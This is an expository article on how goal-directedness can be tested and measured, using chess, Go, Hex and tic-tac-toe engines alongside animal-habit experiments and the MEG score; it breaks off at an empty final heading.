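# Behavioral Tests of Goal-Directedness Applied to Game-Playing Engines

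## What it means to say that a chess program wants to win

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behavior aims at bringing about some outcome. People routinely attribute goals to one another, and also to pets, companies and machines. Knowing an artificial system's goal helps predict what it will do in untested situations, and researchers in AI safety, the field that works on preventing harm from AI systems, would like to detect goals that no designer intended. They disagree about how to detect a goal and about what a goal is. Programs that play chess and Go are good test cases for the rival proposals because the rules define winning, the programs differ widely in design, and researchers can examine their internal workings.

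### Three ways to predict a chess computer

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) considered how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. He described three methods, which he called stances.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts a machine's output from the state of its hardware and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical input through every component. For a chess computer this is possible in principle but hopelessly laborious. People mostly take the physical stance when something has broken. For example, they can predict that a computer standing in flood water will not play chess without reading its program.

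Someone who takes the design stance ignores the hardware and relies on what each part is supposed to do. If they have the program, they can work out the computer's move by following its instructions by hand, as long as the machine works as designed.

An opponent who takes the intentional stance ignores the program as well. The opponent supposes that the machine has certain information (the position, the rules, perhaps the fact that this opponent cannot see four moves ahead) and certain goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defense), then predicts that the machine will make the most reasonable move for a player with that information and those goals.

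According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, that is, by reasoning from how they were designed. Predictions from the intentional stance came true often enough to be useful, and for that reason alone he calls the computer an intentional system, meaning a system whose behavior people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He sets aside the question of whether it *really* has desires, because the calculation is the same if one speaks of "goal-specifications" instead. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when redesigning it and the physical stance when repairing it.

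Dennett acknowledged that these predictions are fragile. They assume that the machine is well designed and works as designed, so they can fail without warning if the program has a blind spot. They also require the predictor to find the best move, which is now the hardest condition to meet because no human can reliably guess what a top engine will play. Coarser predictions are still possible. A grandmaster who could not predict any of an engine's next ten moves can still say with near certainty who will win, by assuming that the engine is trying to win and is good at it.

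Dennett went further in later work. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay that summarizes it, reports his view that any system whose behavior the intentional strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense, with thermostats at the bottom of the scale and people far above them. Dennett imagined Martians intelligent enough to predict human society particle by particle. They would not need to ascribe beliefs and desires to humans, so the ascription depends partly on who is doing the predicting. But they would miss a real pattern in human behavior. Dennett separated the claim that this pattern exists, which he thought beyond doubt, from the claim that something inside the brain has a matching structure, which he thought open. Much of the present disagreement over tests for goals concerns this distinction.

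*Chess bots do not have goals* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes even the modest claim about chess. It points out that a chess program does not object when the opponent makes an illegal move, bait weaker players into mistakes, or seek out more games to win, and that after training it receives no reward for winning. A reply to the post argues that Stockfish, the strongest open-source chess program, is relentless within the domain of valid chess moves, and that the worry about advanced AI concerns a system just as relentless in the real world. Most of the post's list is evidence against a large goal, such as winning as many games as possible by any available means, but not against the smaller goal of winning the current game by legal moves. The remark about reward concerns how training produced the program, which we don't need to know to predict its moves.

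Deciding how narrowly to define a goal is a problem well beyond chess. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, give the example of winning a tennis match versus winning it by a certain margin or within a certain time. A long record of quick, lopsided wins fits all three goals.

### Three kinds of player

Here, "engine" means a complete game-playing program. Most engines search possible continuations and compare the results before choosing a move. They differ in how they guide the search and how they evaluate the positions at the end of it.

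Stockfish combines search with an evaluation function, a formula or small neural network that turns a position into a number, high if the position is good for the side to move. The basic procedure runs as follows:

1. From the present position, generate the legal moves, the opponent's legal replies to each, the answers to those replies, and so on to some depth.
2. Apply the evaluation function to the positions at the end of these lines. A line that ends in checkmate gets an extreme score directly from the rules.
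3. Work backward. Where it is the opponent's turn, assume the reply that is worst for the engine; where it is the engine's turn, assume its best move.
4. Play the move with the best score at the top.

This is the minimax algorithm, and the line of best play it finds for both sides is called the principal variation. Stockfish saves a great deal of computation by skipping branches that cannot change the result. Once it finds one reply that refutes a candidate move, it doesn't need to examine the others. It also deepens the search step by step, so that it has a move ready whenever time runs out.

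AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, instead uses neural networks to guide its search. So do its successor AlphaZero and two open-source engines built on the same pattern, Leela Chess Zero for chess and KataGo for Go. A policy network suggests moves by giving each a probability, and a value network estimates the result of the game. AlphaGo had separate networks for these tasks, while AlphaZero has a single network with two outputs, or heads. The engine uses them in a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which mostly explores the continuations that look best so far. Each round starts at the present position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the engine averages the new estimate into the record of every move on the path. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the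 engine normally plays the move it has tried most often.

At each step down the tree, AlphaZero chooses the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result found so far after that move, P(a) is the policy network's probability for it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of tries for all moves together, and c is a constant. Suppose that c is 1 and that 100 tries have gone by, with results on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Move A averages 0.55, has a probability of 0.5 and has had 80 tries, which gives about 0.61. Move B averages only 0.50 with a probability of 0.3, but has had 15 tries, which gives about 0.69. The next try goes to B. A promising move that the search has neglected thus gets its turn, and a bad one soon stops attracting effort.

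AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusts the policy head toward the moves that the search favored and the value head toward the actual result. Over millions of games, the network learns to suggest much of what the search would have found, without needing to search.

That makes it possible to play without any search. The network takes a position, its policy head gives a probability for each move, and the program plays the most likely one. Leela's network plays well this way, although no part of the program generates or compares continuations. If the network does anything like look-ahead, which means using a representation of future moves to choose the present one, it must do so within a single pass from input to output.

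These designs handle winning in different places. In Stockfish, specific lines of code score a checkmate. In AlphaZero, the rules determine the result of a finished game, and the value head predicts that result. A policy network on its own has no code that scores a win, only millions of numbers adjusted by training.

### Why "it maximizes something" is no test

Two terms from decision theory help state more exactly what a goal might be. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. All the players above have one, whether it comes from a long search or from one pass through a network. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For chess, the natural choice is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. When the outcome is uncertain, the expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied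 by its probability. A move that leads to a win 60 percent of the time, a draw 30 percent and a loss 10 percent has an expected utility of 0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × ½ + 0.1 × 0 = 0.75.

Defining a goal-directed system as one that maximizes the expectation of some utility function doesn't exclude anything, because every system fits the definition. For example, a program that always plays whichever legal move comes first alphabetically when written down has no plan and loses to beginners. Yet it perfectly maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every game in which all the program's moves came first alphabetically and 0 to every other game. We can construct such a function for any policy that picks a definite action in each situation by assigning 1 to the histories in which the system did what its policy prescribes and 0 to the rest. For a program that moves at random, an even simpler function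 works. If all games have the same utility, random play is as good as any other.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2018. Ronny Fernandez's *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes it as the argument that maximizing some utility function does not make a behavior goal-directed, because every behavior maximizes some utility function and not all behaviors are goal-directed. Fernandez calls the argument technically sound but thinks it misses a connection between consistent preferences and goals.

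Shah was criticizing an argument based on coherence theorems. These theorems show that an agent acts as if it were maximizing expected utility if its preferences obey certain axioms, such as that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. An agent that violates the axioms can be led into trades that leave it worse off with nothing in return. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had argued that strong enough optimization should remove every such violation that a human could predict.

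Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asked what incoherent behavior would look like. His example is a traveler who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveler seems to have paid $150 to end up at the start if utility is assigned to momentary states of the world, but may simply like round trips if it is assigned to whole histories. No theorem requires utility to be assigned to states, and doing so would rule out sensible goals such as writing a book that at least one person reads in each of the next thousand years, because no single moment contains enough information to show whether that goal has succeeded. The traveler also never returns to exactly the same state, being slightly older and having new memories. Ngo concluded that observed choices can count as incoherent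 only after someone has decided which differences between outcomes matter, and that it is more honest to speak of goal-directedness and admit the subjective element. He later added that he had lost confidence in his two definitions of coherence, though not in the broad argument.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that coherence can make some behaviors more likely than others without ruling any out. That may well be right about how AI systems develop over time, but it does not help anyone determine whether a particular system has a goal.

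Chess avoids much of the difficulty by convention. Its rules specify which differences between finished games matter, so a tester can fix the utility function before seeing a single move, and an engine can then fail the test, as the alphabetical program does. Dennett's approach offers another solution, since he required the ascription of a goal to be useful for prediction. Nobody can predict anything from the made-up utility function without already knowing the alphabetical rule used to construct it. But someone who has never seen Stockfish can correctly predict the results of thousands of games by assuming that it is trying to win.

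### Five requirements for a definition

Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman reviewed this literature in 2021 and drew from it five requirements that a definition of goal-directedness should meet. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* (2021), a post on how goals might show up inside a system, adopts them as the properties of goal-directed behavior. The requirements reflect what earlier writers expected of the concept, and nobody has derived them from more basic principles.

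A definition must restrict what can count as a goal, or even a program that picks its moves alphabetically will have one. Researchers have not settled where to draw the boundary. Shah (2018), in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" not to, but admitted he had no theory to separate the two.

Ascribing a goal to a system must help us predict its behavior, and the more goal-directed the system is, the more the ascription must help. This makes Dennett's criterion a matter of degree.

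Goal-directed systems should also generalize, adapting to new circumstances so that they keep pursuing the same goal. Shah treats this as close to central, since on his account ascribing a goal to a system means claiming that one can predict its behavior in new situations by working out what would best achieve that goal. Changing the rules of a game can therefore distinguish players who had made identical moves until then.

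The fourth requirement, far-sightedness, comes almost entirely from writers on AI risk, who worry most about systems that weigh the distant consequences of their actions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* drops it from its account of a system's internals because a far-sighted agent and a near-sighted one may differ only in the discount, the number that sets how much less later results count. The chess counterpart is search depth. Stockfish limited to a shallow search will miss a mate many moves away, but it is hard to see why it would want to win any less.

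The last requirement concerns competence, which the review divides into how far a system can get toward its goal and how efficiently it gets there. A system needs some minimum ability to reach its goal, but ability beyond that should not make it count as more goal-directed. A beginner may want to win as badly as a grandmaster but know less about which moves win. Efficiency, however, should rise with goal-directedness. In practice, an observer has trouble telling ability and efficiency apart, because a very weak player and a player with no interest in winning can produce the same scoresheet. Formal scores of goal-directedness have the same problem.

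### Looking at behavior and looking inside

The review's five requirements all leave open what evidence a tester may use. A behavioral test uses only what a system does in given situations. A mechanistic test looks for goals or planning in its code, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* defines an agent as mechanistically goal-directed, roughly, if one can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. The post draws a parallel with honesty, where the behavioral standard is whether someone usually says what is true and the mechanistic standard is whether they care about being truthful.

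Its more exact analogy comes from the theory of computation. A finite automaton is an abstract machine that reads a string of symbols one at a time and accepts or rejects it. A deterministic automaton has exactly one next state for each symbol, while a nondeterministic one may have several. For any nondeterministic automaton, there is a deterministic one that accepts exactly the same strings, though it usually needs exponentially more states. An observer therefore cannot tell from input and output alone which kind of machine it is. The observer can still tell which description is shorter, and in that sense a machine's behavior may be nondeterministic even though its mechanism is deterministic. Likewise, a program that solves mazes may run a systematic search or rely on good rules of thumb, and an observer may not be able to tell which from its path through the maze.

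Stockfish's source code shows that it passes the mechanistic test, because it has separate parts for evaluation and search. AlphaZero also passes, at least as a whole engine. For a network without search, reading the code isn't enough, and researchers have to study the network's internal activity. Whether the behavioral and mechanistic verdicts usually agree is an open question. The post conjectures that, under suitable assumptions, an agent that is goal-directed in its behavior is also goal-directed in its mechanism. A collection of rules of thumb that reliably achieved a complicated goal in many different environments would count against the conjecture. Shah argued that search is neither necessary nor sufficient for goal-directedness. Many people pursue goals with no explicit goal built into their brains, and a program can search merely for actions that begin with the letter A.

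Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that either kind of test measures anything objective. Behavioral tests, they argue, depend on how the tester has formalized goals and agents, and one common formalism treats everything around the agent as chance, which doesn't work when there is a second agent. A mouse that sees another mouse walk away from the cheese has to judge whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and modeling how agents guess at each other's reasons soon becomes intractable. This is less of a problem in chess than in the maze, because both players see the whole board and take turns, and a tester can hold the opponent's policy fixed. Mechanistic tests often start from examples that someone has already labeled as goal-directed, then rely on a small trained model to label new cases. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures how well a formal model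 fits a system. Dennett could have accepted most of that in 1971, and testers can still learn which models best fit a given chess program, since some fit far better than others.

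## Two tic-tac-toe players that make the same moves

Shah's view that ascribing a goal means predicting behavior in new situations rests on an example in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* of two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One computes its move from the position and the rules by minimax, following every line of play to the end of the game. The other looks up its move in a table that lists one for each position. If the table lists the moves that minimax would choose, the two programs play identically, and no amount of watching them play would show which was which.

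Shah then reverses the winning condition, so that whoever gets three in a row loses. The minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to any attentive opponent. The minimax program therefore seems to have been trying to win all along. The table program could still be described as trying to play the moves in its table, but Shah considers that goal too strange and complicated to count.

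In the following position it is X's turn, and the digits mark the empty squares:

```
X  X  3
O  O  6
X  8  O
```

Score a win for X as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. X wants the highest score and O the lowest. Only five continuations exist:

| X plays | What follows | Score, ordinary rule | Score, reversed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X has the top row | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | O plays 3, X plays 8, nobody has a row | ½ | ½ |
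| 6 | O plays 8, X plays 3 and has the top row | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | O plays 3, X plays 6, nobody has a row | ½ | ½ |
| 8 | O plays 6 and has the middle row | 0 | 1 |

Under the ordinary rule, X wins at once by playing 3, so that move is worth 1 and minimax picks it. If X plays 6, O plays 3 and the game is a draw, so 6 is worth ½. If X plays 8, O completes the middle row and wins, so 8 is worth 0. Under the reversed rule, playing 3 loses at once. If X plays 6, O plays 8 and X then has to play 3, so 6 is worth 0 as well. If X plays 8, O has to avoid the middle row and plays 3, and the game is a draw. Minimax therefore picks 8, which was the worst move under the ordinary rule, while the table program still plays 3.

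The minimax program adapts only because it reads the rules. If its programmer had hard-coded "three in a row scores 1", it would still have searched, but it would have played 3 and lost too. Any test that changes the rules must specify how the player gets the new rules.

### Lever presses and spoiled food

Animal psychologists faced the same problem long before anyone applied it to software. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it, or because past rewards have made pressing an automatic response to the sight of the lever. The pressing looks the same in both cases. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) surveys the experiments that distinguish them. It calls an action goal-directed if the action reflects knowledge of how it relates to its consequences and the animal desires the outcome at the moment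 of choice. A habit no longer depends on the outcome's current value.

The standard test is outcome devaluation. The experimenter trains an animal to press a lever for food, makes the food unpleasant, then returns the animal to the lever and counts its presses. *Investigating habits* describes an early version by Adams, who paired the food with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea. The lever delivers no food during the final count, because otherwise a rat pressing out of habit could get the unpleasant food and learn to stop. The pressing was goal-directed if the rat now presses less, and habitual if it presses as before. Rats with modest training press less, but long training can make the pressing habitual, especially on schedules where the reward becomes available only after some time has passed.

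A companion test changes the lever's effect rather than the food. The experimenter makes food equally available whether or not the animal presses, and a goal-directed animal then presses less.

Dolan and Dayan connect this distinction to two kinds of algorithm. A model-based learner builds and searches a tree of possible future states and actions, adding up the values it finds. If an outcome loses its value, the next search takes that into account. A model-free learner stores an estimate of how well each action has turned out in the long run, which it can change only through new experience. The minimax program resembles a model-based learner, and the table program resembles a model-free one, except that it cannot learn.

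People use both model-free and model-based strategies. In a task devised by Daw and colleagues, a player's first choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another, and a second choice made there may earn a reward. When a reward follows one of the rare transitions, a model-free learner repeats its first choice because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner tends to switch, because the other first choice is more likely to lead back to the rewarding situation. A mixture of the two strategies fitted the players' choices best, and the proportions varied widely from person to person. A test of this kind can therefore measure degrees of goal-directedness, which suits the concept better than sorting creatures into two categories.

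The devaluation test also has problems. Experimenters can devalue a reward for people just by telling them it is now worthless, but making people form habits in the laboratory is harder, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. A person who still somewhat likes the food has a good reason to keep working for it. The same mistake in tic-tac-toe would be to reverse the rule without giving the minimax program the new one, and then conclude that the program never had the goal of winning.

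### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns the intuition behind such tests into a formal definition of an agent. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would follow a different policy in a world where its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to make a profit is an agent, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is ideal for blocking the water, but it isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

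The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The experimenter then changes one of the two mechanisms, either by putting the cheese on the left with probability 0.9 or by making the floor icier, so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75. Either change makes left the better choice, with a 0.70 probability of getting the cheese. The mouse counts as an agent if it starts choosing left once it has had the chance to learn about the change.

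Similar experiments can distinguish an agent's goals from its means. If the experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's position and the cheese, a mouse that wants only cheese stops adjusting to the ice, which shows that its position was only a means. In principle, the same procedure could show whether a chess program treats a queen as a goal in itself or only as a means to checkmate. Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithm labels decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions, including that agents choose optimally under every variation the experimenter tries. A minimax tic-tac-toe player meets that condition, but no chess program does.

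The definition is also yes-or-no. Any change of policy in response to the altered mechanism is enough to qualify, so a program that changes one move in a thousand gets the same label as one that changes every move. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is instead a graded score of how much better a system's actions can be predicted by assuming a given goal than by assuming random choice.

The verdict also depends heavily on the human modeler, who must first choose the variables and specify how to measure and alter each one. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the labels make sense only relative to that choice. If the modeler leaves out the real goal, the algorithm labels whatever leads directly to it as the goal instead. A tester who recorded a chess program's captures but not the results of its games might conclude that it played for material. How finely the modeler divides up the system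 can also affect whether the algorithm finds an agent.

### Chess with checkmate reversed

Suppose chess is changed so that the player who gives checkmate loses, and every other rule stays the same, including the duty to get out of check. Each side must try to force the other to deliver mate. Chess puzzles of this kind are called selfmates. There seem to be no published tests of engines under this rule, so most of what follows is inferred from how the programs work, supported by experiments on other games.

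The rule change is tiny. *General Board Game Concepts* (Piette, Stephenson et al., 2021) describes Ludii, a system that can play hundreds of board games from short written descriptions. Each description separates the rules for ending the game from the rules for moving, so a tester can change how the game ends without changing how the pieces move. A chess engine may store its winning condition in several places, some much easier to change than others.

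Stockfish's winning condition is in the code that scores a checkmate. It is also present, less visibly, in the weights of its evaluation network, which were trained on ordinary chess. If the rules changed so that delivering checkmate lost the game, an unmodified copy would still try to checkmate and would lose when it succeeded. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) encountered this limitation with a variant called Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. They explain that Stockfish cannot play Horde because Black's objective is not checkmate, so they used Fairy-Stockfish, a related engine with built-in support for chess variants.

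Suppose a programmer reverses Stockfish's score for checkmate and changes nothing else. This is the closest equivalent to spoiling the rat's food, since it changes the value of an outcome without allowing new training. From its next search, Stockfish should avoid giving checkmate and try to get checkmated wherever a mate is within reach. That response would make it goal-directed by the devaluation test and an agent by the causal definition.

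It would play less well far from any mate, because it would still judge positions by an evaluation made for the other game. The preference for extra pieces might do little harm, since forcing an unwilling opponent to deliver mate takes a lot of material, but the preference for a safe king presumably would do harm.

The programmer could not correct the evaluation by flipping it. The tic-tac-toe position is worth 1 to X under the ordinary rule and ½ under the reversed rule, whereas flipping the evaluation would give 0. Both players plan differently when the rule changes, so the effect on the value of an unfinished game depends on the details of the position.

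AlphaZero and Leela depend more heavily on their trained weights, because their rules code scores only finished games. If the programmer changes only the rules code, the search gets correct information only in lines that reach the end of the game, and in the opening practically none do. In all other lines, the network still steers the engine toward positions that were good under the old rules.

An experiment on the game Hex supports this. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, and the first to connect their two opposite sides of the board wins. In Misère Hex, making the connection loses. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021), in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, used the AlphaZero method to train one network on each version for 20 hours each. The Hex network then played Misère Hex against the Misère network, with its weights unchanged.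 Both sides searched with 800 rounds of MCTS per move. On the 11-by-11 board, the Hex network lost all 300 games. The Misère network did equally badly at ordinary Hex.

Unfamiliarity alone does not explain these losses. Under the ordinary rule, the same 11-by-11 Hex network won every game on a 13-by-13 board against a network trained on that board, and it won 30 percent of its games on a 9-by-9 board. It could cope with a different board but not with a reversed goal, even though its search used the new rules. An AlphaZero-style chess engine would probably do much the same, at least until its search could reach the end of the game. The losses in Hex don't show that the search had no effect, because an engine could avoid every losing connection it foresaw and still lose to a stronger player. A finer test would start from positions where a single move shows which rule the engine is following,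 like the tic-tac-toe position above.

We don't need an experiment to test a frozen policy network that plays without search, because its input describes the position but not the rule for who wins. Reversing that rule doesn't change the input, and the same weights applied to the same input give the same probabilities, so the network plays exactly as before. It therefore gets the same result on Shah's test as the table program, although it computes its moves with a formula instead of looking them up in a list.

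A result from Mészáros and colleagues might seem to contradict this, but it could be explained without a new goal. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's choices in ordinary chess, then entered it in a Horde tournament against five weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish. It made legal moves about 96 percent of the time and won some games, including games as Black, where it had to capture pawns instead of checkmating a king. (The text gives 76 wins out of 250 as Black, but the table of results implies 45, with 76 as the total for both colors.) They call this playing for a different objective. But capturing undefended pieces is also good practice in ordinary chess, so a network that kept playing as it did there would win some Horde games too. A rule change tests for a goal only if the new goal requires different moves from the old ones. The old moves and the new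 goal overlap in Horde, but mostly conflict when checkmate is reversed.

### The maker of the table

A commenter on Shah's post objected that somebody, or some program, had to work out the entries in a table of good moves, and that this work was goal-directed even if looking up the moves is not. Shah agreed that some goal must have determined the choice of this behavior from all the possible ones, but replied that the goal need not be inside the AI system.

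Kenton and colleagues build the objection into their theory. In their example, an engineer rewires a thermostat's heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, so by their definition it is not an agent. The thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The training process is an agent because training in a changed environment would have produced a different policy, but the finished policy, with its weights frozen, generally is not an agent.

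Game-playing networks fit this description well. The Hex network that had lost every game was trained for another 20 hours, this time on Misère Hex, and then won 98 percent of its games against the network trained only on Misère Hex. The comparison favors it because it had trained for twice as long in total, but it certainly adapted. In a similar exercise, *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) changed the rules of chess in several ways, for example by making stalemate a win or letting players capture their own pieces, and trained AlphaZero from scratch for each. AlphaZero learned to play strongly under rules for which nobody had written a strategy. The paper did not test weights trained on standard chess under the new rules.

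Whether to treat the network or its training process as the agent depends on what one wants to predict. The training process responds to a new rule, so treating it as goal-directed gives the right answer when deciding what to train next. Once training is over, it can't respond to anything, so predicting how the finished network will play in a strange position means looking at the network alone. The devaluation test is designed to examine the animal in this second way, without the reward that would allow it to learn again. The causal definition can be applied to either the network or the training process, provided that the tester specifies what the system includes.

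A search engine complicates the division because it can do during a game some of what training does beforehand. If AlphaZero's weights are frozen and its rules code is replaced, the weights still favor moves learned under the old rules, but the search can override them within limits. The test's verdict on the program may therefore change between the opening and the endgame, even though the program stays the same.

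### Flexible about what?

The other objection to Shah's test is that changing the rules tests flexibility and skill as well as goals. A grandmaster playing reversed chess for the first time would play clumsily and might give mate by reflex, and nobody would infer that the grandmaster didn't want to win. A low score is therefore weak evidence by itself. The direction in which play changes is more informative, because a player who starts to avoid giving mate, even ineptly, has responded to the new goal.

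Reversing the winning condition also conflates a change of means with a change of goal, which a goal-directed player should treat differently. If the means change while the goal stays the same, the player should adapt. If the tournament director announces a new goal, whether the player should adopt it depends on what the player already wanted. A player who wants to win under whatever rules apply will switch, while one that wants to checkmate the enemy king will keep trying to do so. An unmodified Stockfish does the latter in reversed chess, playing skillfully toward a checkmate that loses it the game. Under Shah's test, Stockfish falls into the same class as the lookup table, even though the table, unlike Stockfish, can't adapt its means to a fixed goal.

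Changing only the means avoids this confusion. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorized openings are useless, but the goal is still checkmate. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth of six at Chess960. They suggest that Stockfish plays both in the same way, by searching for the best move. The network kept much of its skill but did worse against opponents that compute their moves afresh, which puts it somewhere between the two tic-tac-toe programs. Researchers who test language models use a related method, changing what a model believes about its grader and checking whether its behavior changes accordingly.

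Even a well-chosen rule change can't establish how a program chooses its moves. If the table program had a second table for the reversed rule and a switch to select between them, it would pass Shah's test with no more search than before. A third rule would expose it, but someone could then add a third table. This is practical in tic-tac-toe, where each table needs only a few thousand entries. No table could cover even ordinary chess, so a chess program that played well under many new rules would have to be computing something, but we couldn't tell what it was computing from its moves alone.

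## Stockfish under formal measures of goal-directedness

Changing the rules can show whether a player adapts, but it doesn't give a score comparable across players. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's criterion into such a score, called MEG, which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random choice does. To compute it, a tester needs the system's policy, the utility function and a way to find out what each action leads to.

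### From a goal to a prediction

Knowing that a player wants to win is not enough to predict its moves well, because they also depend on how good the player is. An observer who predicts perfect play will be wrong at the first mistake. MacDermott and colleagues therefore construct one prediction for each average utility that a player could achieve. Each prediction is the most random policy that achieves that utility, because a less random policy would build in assumptions about the player that the goal does not justify. They measure randomness by entropy, −Σ p ln p over the probabilities p of the actions, which is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely.

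The form of these policies follows from a short calculation. Suppose a player has n moves and move i has expected utility uᵢ. We want the probabilities pᵢ with the highest entropy, given that they add up to 1 and that the average utility Σ pᵢuᵢ has some chosen value. Attach a multiplier λ to the first condition and β to the second, then set the derivative with respect to each pᵢ to zero:

−ln pᵢ − 1 + βuᵢ + λ = 0.

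So pᵢ is proportional to exp(βuᵢ), and dividing by the total gives

pᵢ = exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βuⱼ).

MacDermott and colleagues call this a soft-optimal policy and β its rationality parameter. At β = 0, the player moves at random. As β grows, better moves become more likely, and in the limit the player chooses among the best moves with equal probability. When β is negative, the player favors bad moves.

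When one decision follows another, the value of an action depends on what the player will do later. The tester then replaces uᵢ with a quantity Q, computed from the last decision back to the first:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [U + (1/β) ln Σ exp(βQ(s′, a′))].

Here U is the utility received at this step, s′ is the next situation, and the sum runs over the actions a′ available there. The logarithm of the sum acts as a softened maximum. When β is large, it is close to the value of the best next action, and when β is small, it also increases with the number of reasonable options.

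MEG is the predictive accuracy of the soft-optimal policy that best predicts the system, minus the accuracy of random guessing. For each decision with n options, the tester takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the soft-optimal policy gave to the chosen action, subtracts ln(1/n), and averages over what the system does. The score is the highest total that any β gives. That β is easy to find because accuracy has a single peak, where the soft-optimal policy achieves the same expected utility as the system. If the system achieves more, the tester raises β.

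The paper's example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese on its left or its right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it −1, so the mouse averages 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The soft-optimal policy with the same average also goes toward the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires exp(2β) = 4, or β = ln 2. The policy's accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing has an accuracy of ln ½ = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, the policy's predictions become perfect as β goes to infinity, and the mouse scores 0.69.

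MacDermott and colleagues prove that the score lies between zero and the sum of ln n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision. The score is zero for random play and for any utility function that the system's actions cannot affect. A policy reaches the upper limit if it is the only optimal policy or the only worst one.

Multiplying the utility function by a constant or adding a constant to it leaves the score unchanged. This matters because the numbers in a utility function have no natural unit. If the value of the cheese changes from 1 to 2 and the value of its absence from −1 to −2, the best-fitting β is half as large and the predictions are identical. If the tester fixed β at 1 instead, the same change would improve the accuracy for the mouse that always gets the cheese from −0.13 to −0.018, even though its behavior is the same.

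### A windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 rows and 10 columns. The agent starts at the top left and has to reach the top right without entering the cliff squares along the top row. The reward is −1 for each step, −10 for a cliff square and +10 for the goal. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square further up than its move would have taken it.

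In one experiment, an optimal policy acted at random some fraction of the time. Its MEG for the true reward was 2.4 when that fraction was 0.1 and fell to almost zero by 0.6. The version of MEG for unknown goals, which uses a small neural network to search for the utility function over squares that best predicts the behavior, also fell, from 26.1 to about 0.1.

The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is large for a policy that is optimal nine times out of ten. This is probably because soft-optimal policies make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a policy with random slips steps off a cliff as readily as it takes a detour. A chess program that played perfectly except for one random move in ten would have the same problem, because it would give away its queen as readily as it misplaced a pawn.

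The other experiment kept the policy optimal and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and 16.8, then rose slightly to 18.9. It fell because success is weaker evidence that an agent is pursuing a goal when many policies would succeed. The score for an unknown goal stayed between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better. With a single goal square, this score was 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. The best utility function in a class that includes the true one must score at least as high as the true one, but the search for it can get stuck, so MacDermott and colleagues treat its result as a lower bound.

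### Thirty legal moves

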